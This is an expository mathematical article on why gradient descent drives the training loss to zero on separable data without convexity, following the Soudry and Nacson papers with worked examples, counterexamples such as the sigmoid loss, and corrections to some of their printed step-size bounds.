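# When gradient descent reaches a global minimum without convexity: the separable-data results of Soudry and Nacson and their limits

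## Separable data, margins and minima at infinity

Almost all modern neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network's weights are adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples whose correct answers are known. The training loss combines the network's errors on those examples into one number, and gradient descent lowers that number by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest.

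Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. If the loss is convex, roughly a single bowl, going downhill leads to the bottom. The training loss of a neural network is almost never convex, and when it has many valleys, gradient descent may end in a high one. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) presents it as a puzzle that researchers observe gradient descent typically reaching a global minimum in certain settings, even though it may stop at weights that are far from optimal.

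Several papers on classification, the task of sorting inputs into classes, partly answer whether gradient descent reaches a global minimum without convexity. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can divide. They proved that the loss goes to zero even if the loss function is not convex, and that with the usual loss functions the weights turn toward the boundary with the largest margin. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) treats the variant of gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied other loss functions and networks of several linear layers, and Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous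 and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, studied nonlinear deep models. According to Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero, but Nacson's two 2019 papers assume it, so they don't show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in deep models.

### Loss, steps and critical points

In the simplest classification task, a training example consists of a list of numbers x and a label y, either +1 or −1. The classifier turns x into a score f(x) and predicts the label with the same sign. The product u = y·f(x) is the correct-label score. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence in the right answer. A loss function ℓ converts u into a penalty, and the training loss adds up the penalties over all N examples:

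L(w) = ℓ(u₁) + ℓ(u₂) + … + ℓ(u_N)

A linear model gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of the entries of x weighted by w, so its correct-label score is u = y(w·x). The usual loss ℓ is the logistic loss, ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)), where log is the natural logarithm. Cross-entropy, the standard loss in deep learning, extends the logistic loss to more than two classes.

One step of gradient descent is

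w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)),

where the gradient ∇L collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every weight and the step size η sets how far the weights move. As η shrinks toward zero, the sequence of steps becomes a continuous path, dw/dt = −∇L(w), which mathematicians call gradient flow. Many theorems in this area concern gradient flow, since it is often easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out. One reason is that the loss cannot rise along the continuous path, whereas a step of finite length can overshoot.

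A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that lands exactly on one stays there. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) give the other standard definitions in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*: at a global minimum no weights have a lower loss, at a local minimum no nearby weights do, and a saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes a proof.

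Without convexity, classical theory guarantees much less. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and the step size η is at most 1/β, every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². The loss never goes below zero, so these drops have a finite sum, and the gradient must shrink toward zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives this guarantee for non-convex functions. It applies only to the gradient, so the loss may level off at any value.

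Such levelling off is easy to produce on purpose. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) trained a multilayer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. From a default starting point, the loss fell from 4.60 to 0.006. They then started the same kind of network at weights that reproduce a trained linear classifier, and the loss barely moved, from 1.5702 to 1.5699. When they instead added a large constant to the network's initial bias terms, the loss ended at 2.33, about that of a uniform guess among ten classes (log 10 ≈ 2.30). The final gradients were small but not exactly zero, so the runs show only that training stalled. A theorem in the same paper shows that exact local minima exist, because a multilayer network inherits those of a linear classifier. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks avoid bad minima in practice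 because people have tuned starting points and optimizers over many years.

### A minimum that no finite weights attain

In a linear model with one weight w and one example, x = 1 with label +1, the correct-label score is u = w. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)), is 0.313 at u = 1, 0.0067 at u = 5 and 0.000045 at u = 10. It keeps falling as u grows but never reaches zero, because exp(−u) is positive for every finite u. The slope, −1/(1 + exp(u)), is negative everywhere, so the loss has no critical point. Its infimum, or greatest lower bound, is zero, and the global minimum is said to be at infinity because no finite weight attains that value.

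Under gradient flow from w = 0, the equation dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w)) has the solution w + exp(w) = t + 1. The weight keeps growing at a decreasing rate, so training never finishes. The weight passes 1 at time 2.7, 5 at time 152 and 10 at about time 22,035.

The same happens with many examples whenever some weight vector gives all of them a positive correct-label score. Multiplying that vector by a constant c multiplies every score by c, so every penalty goes to zero as c grows. Data that admit such a vector are linearly separable. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), by contrast, is zero for u ≥ 1, and Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent on it typically stops at finite weights that depend on the starting point. With the logistic loss on linearly separable data, "gradient descent converges to the global minimum" has to mean that the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without bound.

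The prediction depends only on the sign of the score, which stays the same when w is multiplied by a positive constant. The boundary between the classes therefore depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. So a classifier can still be useful as its weights grow to infinity, and what matters is the limit of w/‖w‖.

### Margin and normalized margin

Soudry and colleagues illustrate their results with a small dataset in the plane, built around four points: (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their reflections through the origin, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), with label −1. Reflecting a point and flipping its label leaves its correct-label score unchanged, so two scores describe all four examples.

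The margin of a classifier is its smallest correct-label score over the training examples. It is positive exactly when every prediction is right. Multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, which makes it a flawed measure of quality. The normalized margin removes this dependence on the size of the weights. For a linear model, it is the margin divided by ‖w‖, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Four choices of weights show how these quantities differ.

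| Weights w | The two scores | Margin | Length of w | Normalized margin | Logistic loss, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| (10, 0) | 5 and 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| (5, 5) | 10 and 10 | 10 | 7.07 | 1.41 | 0.00018 |

The weights (10, 0) have a far lower loss than (1, 1), although their boundary runs much closer to the data. A low loss may therefore reflect long weights as much as a good direction. The max-margin direction, which has the largest normalized margin, is (1, 1) here, with a margin of √2. An older method, the hard-margin support vector machine, computes this direction by finding the shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1. For these four points, that w is (0.5, 0.5).

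Many other directions classify all four points correctly. They span an angle of about 127 degrees, and the loss tends to zero along each of them as the weights grow, so the limiting loss is the same for all of them. Gradient descent nevertheless turns toward (1, 1). This is an implicit bias, meaning a tendency that comes from the training algorithm and not from an explicit term in the objective.

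The definition of the margin needs one change for neural networks. Many networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all their weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is typically the number of layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) therefore divides the margin by ‖θ‖^L.

### Two meanings of "non-convex"

A training loss can be non-convex because the loss function ℓ is itself non-convex, as with the sigmoid loss ℓ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(u)). This loss is convex where the prediction is right and concave where it is wrong, and it levels off at 1 for badly misclassified examples (*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?*, 2023). Even with a linear score, a non-convex ℓ can create bad minima. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, gives a case with one weight and two examples,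 which have inputs 10 and 0.7 and target outputs 0.55 and 0.25. The squared error of a neuron with output 1/(1 + exp(−wx)) then has a global minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0.01 and another local minimum of about 0.30 near w = −1.6. The number of local minima can grow quickly with more examples and weights; ten examples in two dimensions can produce 25.

These examples conflict because no single w gives both target outputs. Auer and colleagues also prove that if some weights fit every example exactly, and the loss and the neuron's response are monotone, the only minimum is the global one. This condition on the data takes the place of convexity, and Soudry and colleagues use linear separability in a similar way. Their results do not cover every non-convex ℓ, however. The loss must be strictly decreasing, and its slope must not approach zero for very negative scores, which excludes the sigmoid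 loss. A loss that falls steeply, then gently, then steeply again before it flattens toward zero is non-convex and can meet these conditions.

Deep networks introduce non-convexity in another way, because their layers multiply. Sun and colleagues use the smallest possible example, (vw − 1)², with one weight v on top of another weight w. The loss is 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), which no convex function allows. The square is convex, so the product alone causes this. In this example every local minimum is still global, and the origin is a saddle point. Using the same product in the logistic loss of the one-example problem above gives log(1 + exp(−vw)). The origin is then a critical point with loss 0.69, whereas the model with a single weight had no critical point. Splitting one weight into two has therefore created a point where gradient descent can stop, with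 the same data and the same ℓ.

Nonlinear activations can create more bad local minima. The common ReLU activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a ReLU between w and v in Sun's example, every negative w gives an output of zero and a constant loss of 1, so every point in that region is a bad local minimum. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) shows that less contrived problems have them too, though in its experiments, with sizes up to 20, they disappeared once the network had two more neurons than the network that generated the answers.

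The logistic and cross-entropy losses are convex functions of the scores, so when people train a deep network with them, the non-convexity comes entirely from the network. A theorem that allows a non-convex ℓ on a linear score relaxes a condition that these losses already meet.

### Two meanings of "separable"

Data are linearly separable if some weight vector w gives every training example a positive value of y(w·x). Authors who study networks often use "separable" or "realizable" to mean something else. In the paper on lexicographic margins, Nacson and colleagues call a problem realizable if the model is able to classify all the training data perfectly. Lyu and Li's "separability" assumption requires that the network actually does so at some point during training. They add in a footnote that this does not mean zero loss. For example, the weights (1, 0) in the table above classify every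 example correctly but have a loss of 1.35. Data that the network has classified perfectly are best called fitted, so that "linearly separable" refers only to a property of the data.

Three points on a line separate the two notions completely. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, put examples at −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. No threshold on the line has both outer points on one side and the middle point on the other. They train the network

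f(x) = max(wx + b, 0) + max(−wx + b, 0) + g,

which has two ReLU neurons and three weights. At w = 2, b = 0, g = −1 its outputs are 1, −1 and 1, so it fits the data. Doubling all three weights doubles the outputs, and the logistic loss again has its minimum at infinity.

But the landscape also has a dead region, where b ≤ −|w|. There, both neurons output zero on all three examples, so the network outputs the constant g. The gradient with respect to w and b is zero, so gradient descent can adjust only g. The lowest training loss it can then reach is log(27/4), about 1.91, at g = log 2.

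Mixing up these meanings causes most of the confusion about the results. Soudry and colleagues write "We do not require convexity", and they prove this for a linear score on linearly separable data. A reader with deep networks in mind may take "convexity" to cover the multiplied layers and "separable" to cover any data the network can fit, and so conclude that gradient descent brings every such network to zero loss. Nguyen's three points are a counterexample. The logistic loss is convex and the network can fit the data, but gradient descent that starts in the dead region never gets the loss below 1.91.

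## Why the loss goes to zero for a linear model without convexity

Gradient descent can stall on Nguyen's three points because the network has a region where small changes to its neurons leave the output unchanged. A linear score has no such region. If the data are also linearly separable, moving the weights in a single direction raises the correct-label score of every example, wherever the weights are. Soudry and colleagues base their proof on this fact. The proof requires a condition on the loss function that is much weaker than convexity, though easy to misstate slightly.

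### The assumptions and the lemma

To shorten the formulas, Soudry and colleagues multiply each input by its label, so x_n stands for y_n·x_n from here on. The correct-label score of example n is then u_n = w·x_n. The notation also covers a model with a bias term, since a bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

Assumption 1 is linear separability: some vector w* satisfies w*·x_n > 0 for every n. Assumption 2 concerns the loss function ℓ and has several parts:

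- ℓ is positive and differentiable, and its slope ℓ′(u) is negative at every score u.
- ℓ(u) and ℓ′(u) both tend to zero as u goes to plus infinity.
- ℓ is β-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β per unit of score.
- ℓ′(u) does not tend to zero as u goes to minus infinity.

Under these assumptions, Lemma 1 covers gradient descent from any starting point with any fixed step size

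η < 2/(β σ_max²).

Here σ_max is the largest singular value of the matrix X whose columns are the x_n, or the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. Under the lemma's conditions, the training loss L(w(t)) tends to zero, the length of w(t) tends to infinity, and every score u_n tends to plus infinity.

For the four points in the previous section, σ_max² is 8. The slope of the logistic loss changes by at most 1/4 per unit of score, so the lemma applies to every step size below 1.

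### From a vanishing gradient to growing scores

The gradient of the training loss is X times the list of slopes, ∇L(w) = ℓ′(u₁)x₁ + … + ℓ′(u_N)x_N. Moving the weights a distance d changes the list of scores by at most σ_max·d, hence the list of slopes by at most β·σ_max·d, hence the gradient by at most β·σ_max²·d. A function whose gradient changes no faster than that lies below a parabola of known curvature, and evaluating the parabola after one step of gradient descent gives

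L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − η(1 − ηβσ_max²/2) ‖∇L(w(t))‖².

The bracket is positive exactly when η is below 2/(βσ_max²). As in the classical guarantee for smooth functions, the drops in the loss cannot add up to more than L(w(0)), so the squared gradients have a finite sum:

Σ ‖∇L(w(t))‖² ≤ L(w(0)) / (η(1 − ηβσ_max²/2)).

The gradient therefore tends to zero, which leaves open the height at which the loss levels off.

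Separability settles much of that question. Let w* now be the separating vector of length 1 with the largest margin γ, so that w*·x_n ≥ γ > 0 for every n. Projecting the negative gradient on w* gives

−w*·∇L(w) = Σ |ℓ′(u_n)| (w*·x_n) ≥ γ Σ |ℓ′(u_n)|.

Because w* has length 1, the left side is at most ‖∇L(w)‖, and so

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ γ (|ℓ′(u₁)| + … + |ℓ′(u_N)|).

All the slopes are nonzero at finite scores, so the right side is positive for every finite w and the loss has no finite critical point. The inequality also gives the stronger result that when the gradient tends to zero, the N slopes must each tend to zero, because the examples' contributions to the gradient cannot cancel one another.

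For any number M, the size of the slope has a positive lower bound over all scores u ≤ M, because the slope is continuous, is never zero at finite scores, and stays away from zero as u tends to minus infinity. Once the sizes of all the slopes stay below that bound, every score exceeds M. Since M was arbitrary, every u_n tends to plus infinity, so each ℓ(u_n) and the total loss tend to zero. The weights must also grow without bound, because u_n is at most ‖w‖·‖x_n‖.

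The printed proof is shorter. Soudry and colleagues show that no finite critical point exists, cite the result that the gradient vanishes, and conclude that all scores must end up positive "since only then" do the slopes vanish. The condition at minus infinity justifies that last step.

The argument does not use convexity. It relies instead on separability, a strictly negative slope, smoothness and a lower bound on the loss. Without separability, the gradients of different examples can cancel. If the input 1 occurs once with label +1 and once with label −1, the logistic loss has its minimum at w = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, about 1.39. Without a strictly negative slope, training can end at finite weights, as it does with the hinge loss. Smoothness keeps a step from overshooting. The loss is assumed to be positive, but any lower bound would work.

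The condition at minus infinity is the only part of convexity that the lemma still requires. A convex decreasing loss always meets it, because its slope never gets steeper from left to right, so the slope is at least as steep at every negative score as at zero. A non-convex loss may get flatter toward the left, as long as its slope does not approach zero.

Lemma 1 does not give a convergence rate. If the loss has an exponential tail, meaning that its slope shrinks like exp(−u) as the score u grows, the paper's main theorem shows that L falls like 1/t and the weights turn toward the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues also show that the cross-entropy loss goes to zero on separable data, while the weights diverge, for linear classifiers with more than two classes.

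### A non-convex loss that meets the assumptions

Adding three times the sigmoid loss to the logistic loss gives

ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)) + 3/(1 + exp(u)).

Let s = 1/(1 + exp(u)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the score u rises. The mixed loss has slope −s(4 − 3s) and second derivative s(1 − s)(4 − 6s). The second derivative is negative when s > 2/3, or equivalently when u < −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The table compares the mixed loss with the sigmoid loss alone.

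| Score u | Mixed loss | Its slope | Sigmoid loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.00 | −1.005 | 0.998 | −0.0025 |
| −4 | 6.96 | −1.04 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| −2 | 4.77 | −1.20 | 0.881 | −0.105 |
| 0 | 2.19 | −1.25 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.485 | −0.434 | 0.119 | −0.105 |
| 5 | 0.027 | −0.027 | 0.0067 | −0.0066 |

The mixed loss is not convex, because the average of its values at −6 and −2 is 6.88, which is less than its value of 6.96 at the midpoint. But it meets every part of Assumption 2. It is positive, its slope is negative everywhere because 4 − 3s is at least 1, and both the loss and its slope go to zero as the score goes to plus infinity. Its slope changes by at most 0.47 per unit of score. As the score goes to minus infinity, the slope flattens from its steepest value, −4/3, to −1, so it does not approach zero.

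For example, the label-signed points (1, 0) and (−2, 1) are linearly separable because the vector (1, 3) gives both a score of 1. It is also the shortest vector that gives both a score of at least 1, so the largest normalized margin is γ = 1/√10, about 0.32. The largest singular value satisfies σ_max² = 3 + 2√2, about 5.83, so Lemma 1 covers step sizes below 0.73.

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = (2, 0), where the point (1, 0) has a score of 2 and the point (−2, 1) has a score of −4. With η = 0.5, the model classifies both points correctly after two steps, misclassifies (1, 0) after the third, and classifies both correctly from the fourth step on. By the eighth step, the total loss has fallen from 7.45 to 2.16. A misclassified example would have a loss of at least 2.19, the loss at a score of zero. Since the total loss cannot rise again, no example can be misclassified from then on.

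The proof of the lemma also limits how many steps gradient descent can take from weights that misclassify a point. At each such step, the misclassified point's slope is steeper than 1, so the gradient is longer than γ and the step lowers the loss by at least 0.0158. The loss starts at 7.45 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 471 such steps. The actual run has three (from the starting point and from the weights after one and three steps), so the bound is very loose, but it holds for a non-convex loss and a poor starting point.

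### The sigmoid loss leaves a point misclassified

We can drop the logistic part and train on the same two points, from the same start, with only the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(u)). This loss is positive, smooth and strictly decreasing, and it tends to zero at plus infinity. By the projection argument, the gradient of the training loss is nonzero at every finite w. The sigmoid loss violates only the part of Assumption 2 about minus infinity, because its slope tends to zero there.

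Write the weights as (a, b) and let p(u) = exp(u)/(1 + exp(u))², the size of the sigmoid's slope, which is the same at u and −u. The scores are a and b − 2a, and gradient flow obeys

da/dt = p(a) − 2p(2a − b), db/dt = p(2a − b).

At the start, a = 2 and b = 0. In the table, the correctly classified point (1, 0) has slope 0.105 and the badly misclassified point (−2, 1) only 0.018. Although the misclassified point counts double in the equation for a, the first weight still increases at a rate of 0.105 − 0.035 = 0.070. This lowers the score of (−2, 1) further, which flattens its slope even more.

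The second weight b always increases, but not by enough to bring the point to the correct side. Let r be the ratio p(2a − b)/p(a). As long as b is at most 0.4, r is at most 0.261·exp(2 − a), which is less than 1/2, so a keeps increasing. Dividing the two equations gives db/da = r/(1 − 2r). Integrating the bound on this from a = 2 to infinity gives −½ ln(1 − 0.522), or about 0.37, so b never reaches 0.4. Numerically, it levels off near 0.21. The first weight a grows without bound, because its speed would still be positive at any finite limit.

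So a grows without bound while b stays below 0.4. The score of (1, 0) tends to plus infinity, the score of (−2, 1) tends to minus infinity, and the total loss falls slowly from 1.10 toward 1, even though the weights (10, 30) have a total loss of about 0.00009. Gradient descent with step sizes up to 0.5 has the same outcome, although the lemma's formula allows any step size below about 3.6.

Here, as in the lemma, the gradient tends to zero, the landscape has no finite critical point and ‖w‖ → ∞. The lemma's other two conclusions fail. The problem has no bad local minima, but this doesn't help because the path goes to infinity along a plateau. To rule this out, the loss would need a slope that stays away from zero for badly misclassified points.

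A better starting point can make up for the missing condition. Suppose the total sigmoid loss falls below 1 at some point in training, and the steps are small enough that it never rises again. Then no single example's penalty can approach 1, so no score can drift toward minus infinity, and the last step of the proof works as before. On these two points, the total loss is 1 at w = 0 and the first step lowers it, so gradient descent from zero reaches zero loss. With three or more examples, the total loss at w = 0 is N/2, which is above 1, and the argument no longer applies.

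Soudry and colleagues left the condition out of an earlier version of their paper, which listed sigmoidal losses among those that Assumption 2 covers. Their journal version of November 2018 adds the condition and drops sigmoidal losses from the list. Nacson and colleagues, who restate the theorem to extend it to other tails, define a "strict monotone loss" without the condition. The sigmoid loss has an exponential tail on the right, so it satisfies every assumption in their restatement, and the two points above are a counterexample to that restatement. Restoring the condition fixes this, and the logistic loss, for which people mostly use the theorem, always met the condition.

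### Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step

People rarely compute the full gradient when they train large models. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces it at each step with the gradient on a minibatch, a small subset of B examples:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/B) Σ ℓ′(u_n) x_n, summed over the minibatch.

One pass over the data, called an epoch, takes K = N/B steps. Measured per epoch, η/B corresponds to the step size η in ordinary gradient descent on the summed loss.

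SGD with a fixed step size η usually doesn't converge. For example, with one weight w and two examples whose losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the total loss is smallest at w = 0, where the two gradients are −2 and 2 and cancel. A step that uses only one example moves w away from 0, so w keeps jumping around in a range that shrinks only if η does. Convergence proofs therefore assume step sizes that shrink to zero, average the weights over time, or impose extra conditions on the shape of the loss.

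Yet Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, report that a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant step size drives its training loss to zero anyway. They explain the effect in the linear case, where cancellation is impossible. Their key lemma states that for any list v of non-negative numbers,

‖Xv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖.

The proof is the projection from before: w*·Xv is a sum of terms v_n(w*·x_n), which is at least γ times the sum of the v_n, and that sum is at least ‖v‖. Taking v_n = |ℓ′(u_n)| gives a lower bound on the full gradient in terms of the slopes. A minibatch gradient, for its part, is at most σ_max times the length of its own list of slopes. Putting the two together,

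‖minibatch gradient‖ ≤ σ_max · √(Σ ℓ′(u_n)²) ≤ (σ_max/γ) ‖∇L(w)‖.

When the full gradient is small, every minibatch therefore moves the weights only a little, so the noise in SGD goes to zero with the gradient even at a fixed η. The factor σ_max/γ is 2 for the four points of the previous section and about 7.6 for the points (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

The theorem covers two ways to choose minibatches. In sampling with replacement, each step draws a minibatch at random, with the same chance for each example, regardless of earlier draws. In sampling without replacement, each epoch divides the data into minibatches, so that each example occurs exactly once per epoch. The data can be reshuffled before each pass, as is usual, or kept in a fixed order, or even ordered by an adversary. Under either scheme, if the fixed η is small enough, the loss tends to zero, every score tends to plus infinity, and the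 squared lengths of the steps have a finite sum. This happens with probability 1 when sampling with replacement, and with certainty when sampling without replacement.

For sampling with replacement, the proof follows the expected loss. The expected minibatch gradient is 1/K times the full gradient, which gives the expected decrease. The expected squared length of the minibatch gradient, which measures the harm from overshooting, also carries a factor 1/K and is at most σ_max²/(Kγ²) times ‖∇L‖². Since K divides both terms, it drops out of the comparison between them, and the largest permitted η is exactly proportional to the minibatch size. This matches a rule of thumb for deep networks, that one may raise the step size in proportion to the minibatch. The paper prints the bound as

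η/B < 2γ²/(βσ_max²).

That formula has a slip in it. The proof uses β as the smoothness constant of the total loss L, whereas the paper itself notes that L is only βσ_max²-smooth. With the correct constant the same argument gives

η/B < 2γ²/(βσ_max⁴).

Rescaling the inputs confirms the correction. Multiplying every input by 10 makes each gradient step affect the scores 100 times as strongly, so a valid bound on the step size must shrink by a factor of 100. The corrected bound does, but the printed one stays the same because γ² and σ_max² grow by the same factor.

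Sampling without replacement needs a different argument, because an adversary's order has no helpful average. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* compares a whole epoch with a single full-gradient step from the epoch's starting weights. The two differ only because the weights drift during the epoch, and the lemma limits the drift to a multiple of ‖∇L‖ that shrinks with η. The bound is

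η/B < min[ 1/(2Kβσ_max²), γ/(2βσ_max³(K + σ_max/γ)) ],

which is roughly proportional to 1/K when an epoch has many steps. This proof uses the right smoothness constant. For the four points and the logistic loss, the bounds come out as follows.

| Minibatch size B | Steps per epoch K | η/B with replacement (corrected) | η/B without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
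| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.042 |

In the last row the minibatch is the entire dataset, so both schemes are plain gradient descent, for which Lemma 1 permits any step below 1. The stochastic bounds are 4 and 24 times smaller than this exact limit. They are sufficient conditions and can't be used to predict the step size at which SGD breaks down. The paper's experiment supports this. On 2,048 examples, the loss converged with η/B set to the printed bound, which is well above the corrected one, and the curves for different minibatch sizes practically coincided.

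As printed, the paper's Assumption 2 requires the limit of ℓ′(u) as u → ∞ to be both zero and nonzero, so no function satisfies it. The proof needs the nonzero limit to be at minus infinity, as in Soudry and colleagues. The paper also proves that the length of w(t) diverges at any step size, but the sigmoid example shows that this does not by itself mean gradient descent succeeds.

Gradient descent can converge faster if the step size is not fixed. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) lets the step grow as the loss shrinks, up to the reciprocal of the current loss. Its proof relies on the convexity of the logistic loss, so the speed-up, unlike the fixed-step result, does not carry over to losses such as the mixed one above.

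### The exponential loss and its missing smoothness constant

Soudry and colleagues list the exponential loss, ℓ(u) = exp(−u), among the losses that meet Assumption 2, but retract this in a footnote. The second derivative of this loss is exp(−u), which grows without limit as the score becomes more negative, so no single β bounds it everywhere. The formula 2/(βσ_max²) therefore gives no step size.

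Their way around this uses the fact that the curvature of the exponential loss is large only where the loss itself is large. The matrix of second derivatives of L is the sum of exp(−u_n)·x_n x_nᵀ. If R is the length of the longest input, the curvature in any direction is at most

R² (exp(−u₁) + … + exp(−u_N)) = R² L(w).

If η ≤ 1/(R² L(w(t))), the loss at first falls along the straight line from w(t) to w(t+1). As long as it stays below its starting value, the curvature is at most R² L(w(t)) ≤ 1/η, so after a fraction s of the step the loss has dropped by at least η‖∇L‖²(s − s²/2). This bound is positive for all s up to 1, so the loss stays below its starting value for the whole step. Because the loss is lower at w(t+1), the curvature bound is lower too, and the same η satisfies the condition for the next step. By induction, R² L(w(0)) serves as a smoothness constant for the entire run, although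 it is not one for the function as a whole. The rest of the proof of Lemma 1 then goes through, since the slope of exp(−u) gets steeper as u goes to minus infinity.

The footnote requires η < 1/L(w(0)), and Nacson and colleagues write the inequalities as β(t) ≤ L(w(t)) ≤ L(w(0)), where β(t) is the local curvature. Neither includes the factor R², so the chain is valid as written only for inputs of length at most 1. For the four points, whose squared length is 2.5, the loss at w = 0 is 4 but the largest curvature there is 8, which is within the bound of 10 that includes the factor. Later papers include the scale explicitly. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) proves that the loss never rises if η ≤ 1/(c² L(w(0))), where c is R for the exponential loss. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) treats the exponential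 loss as a standard case of a function whose smoothness varies from place to place, and the squared length of the longest input again sets the scale.

However, the step size now depends on the starting point, whereas Lemma 1 allows any w(0) once η is fixed. With the exponential loss, a single example of length 1 that starts at a score of −10 contributes exp(10), about 22,000, to the loss, so the argument only covers step sizes below 0.000045.

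The exponential loss does need a limit on the step size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) gives an example with two linearly separable points, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both with label +1 and with γ below 1/4. If η is at least 4, the first weight starts between 0 and 2, and the second weight starts at least 1 away from zero, then the exponential loss goes to infinity. With γ = 0.2, η = 4 and a start at (0, 1), the loss is 3.1 at first, about 2,700 after one step, and more than exp(10,000) after two. Both weights diverge, and the second changes sign at every step. The weight vector also grows without limit when training succeeds, but here its direction never settles. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the exponential loss's unbounded gradient. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, and they prove that this loss goes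 to zero at any constant step size on linearly separable data, under mild conditions on the support vectors.

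## One trained layer and deep linear networks

The lemma of Soudry and colleagues covers a score that is linear in the weights, and some networks are close to that case. If training changes only one layer of a ReLU network, the score is linear in that layer's weights until some neuron switches on or off. A deep linear network has several weight matrices and no activation functions, so its score is linear in the input but contains products of weights.

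### A ReLU network with one trained layer

Soudry and colleagues consider a ReLU network of any depth without bias terms, in which gradient descent changes one weight matrix W and leaves the others alone. For a given example, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. While this on/off pattern lasts, every ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, and the network's output for example n is

f(x_n) = δ_n · W v_n.

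Here v_n is the output of the layers below W, and δ_n lists the factors by which the layers above multiply the outputs of W when computing the score. Neither changes while the pattern stays the same. If we write the entries of W as one long vector w, the score is w·z_n, where z_n contains every product of an entry of δ_n with an entry of v_n. Training W is then the same as training a linear model on the transformed inputs z_n.

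Their Corollary 8 assumes that the training loss goes to zero and that, after some time, no ReLU input changes sign. From then on the problem is linear, and the transformed inputs must be linearly separable, since otherwise the loss could not go to zero. For a loss with an exponential tail, their theorem on linear models then shows that w turns toward the max-margin direction for the transformed inputs.

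A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the premises. Let f(x) = max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0), with the output weights fixed at 1, and take the examples x = 1 and x = −1, both with label +1. No linear score wx is positive on both. If gradient descent starts at (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1), the first neuron is on only for x = 1 and the second only for x = −1, so the transformed inputs are (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are linearly separable. Gradient descent raises w₁ and lowers w₂ forever, so no neuron switches and the loss goes to zero.

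From the start (1, 1), both neurons are off for x = −1, so its transformed input is (0, 0), its score stays at zero, and the logistic loss never falls below log 2, about 0.69. No neuron switches in this run either. The premise about the loss is therefore a substantive assumption, and the corollary does not help to establish it. Soudry and colleagues point out that the problem is non-convex unless the trained layer is the last one. In the example, the logistic loss is 0.63 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 1.39 at their midpoint.

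The premise about signs is harder to judge, because the obvious argument for it assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which is what the corollary is meant to prove. If the direction does converge, a neuron's input on an example can keep changing sign only if the limiting direction makes that input exactly zero, which seems rare.

The printed conclusion is that w turns toward the shortest weights for which the network gives every example a correct-label score of at least 1, but the proof supports this only with the on/off pattern held fixed. Suppose the output weights in the example are 1 and 2 and the only training example is x = 1. If w starts at (1, −1), the second neuron stays off, w₁ grows, and the direction tends to (1, 0), with a normalized margin of 1. In the direction (1, 2), both neurons are on and the normalized margin is √5, about 2.24.

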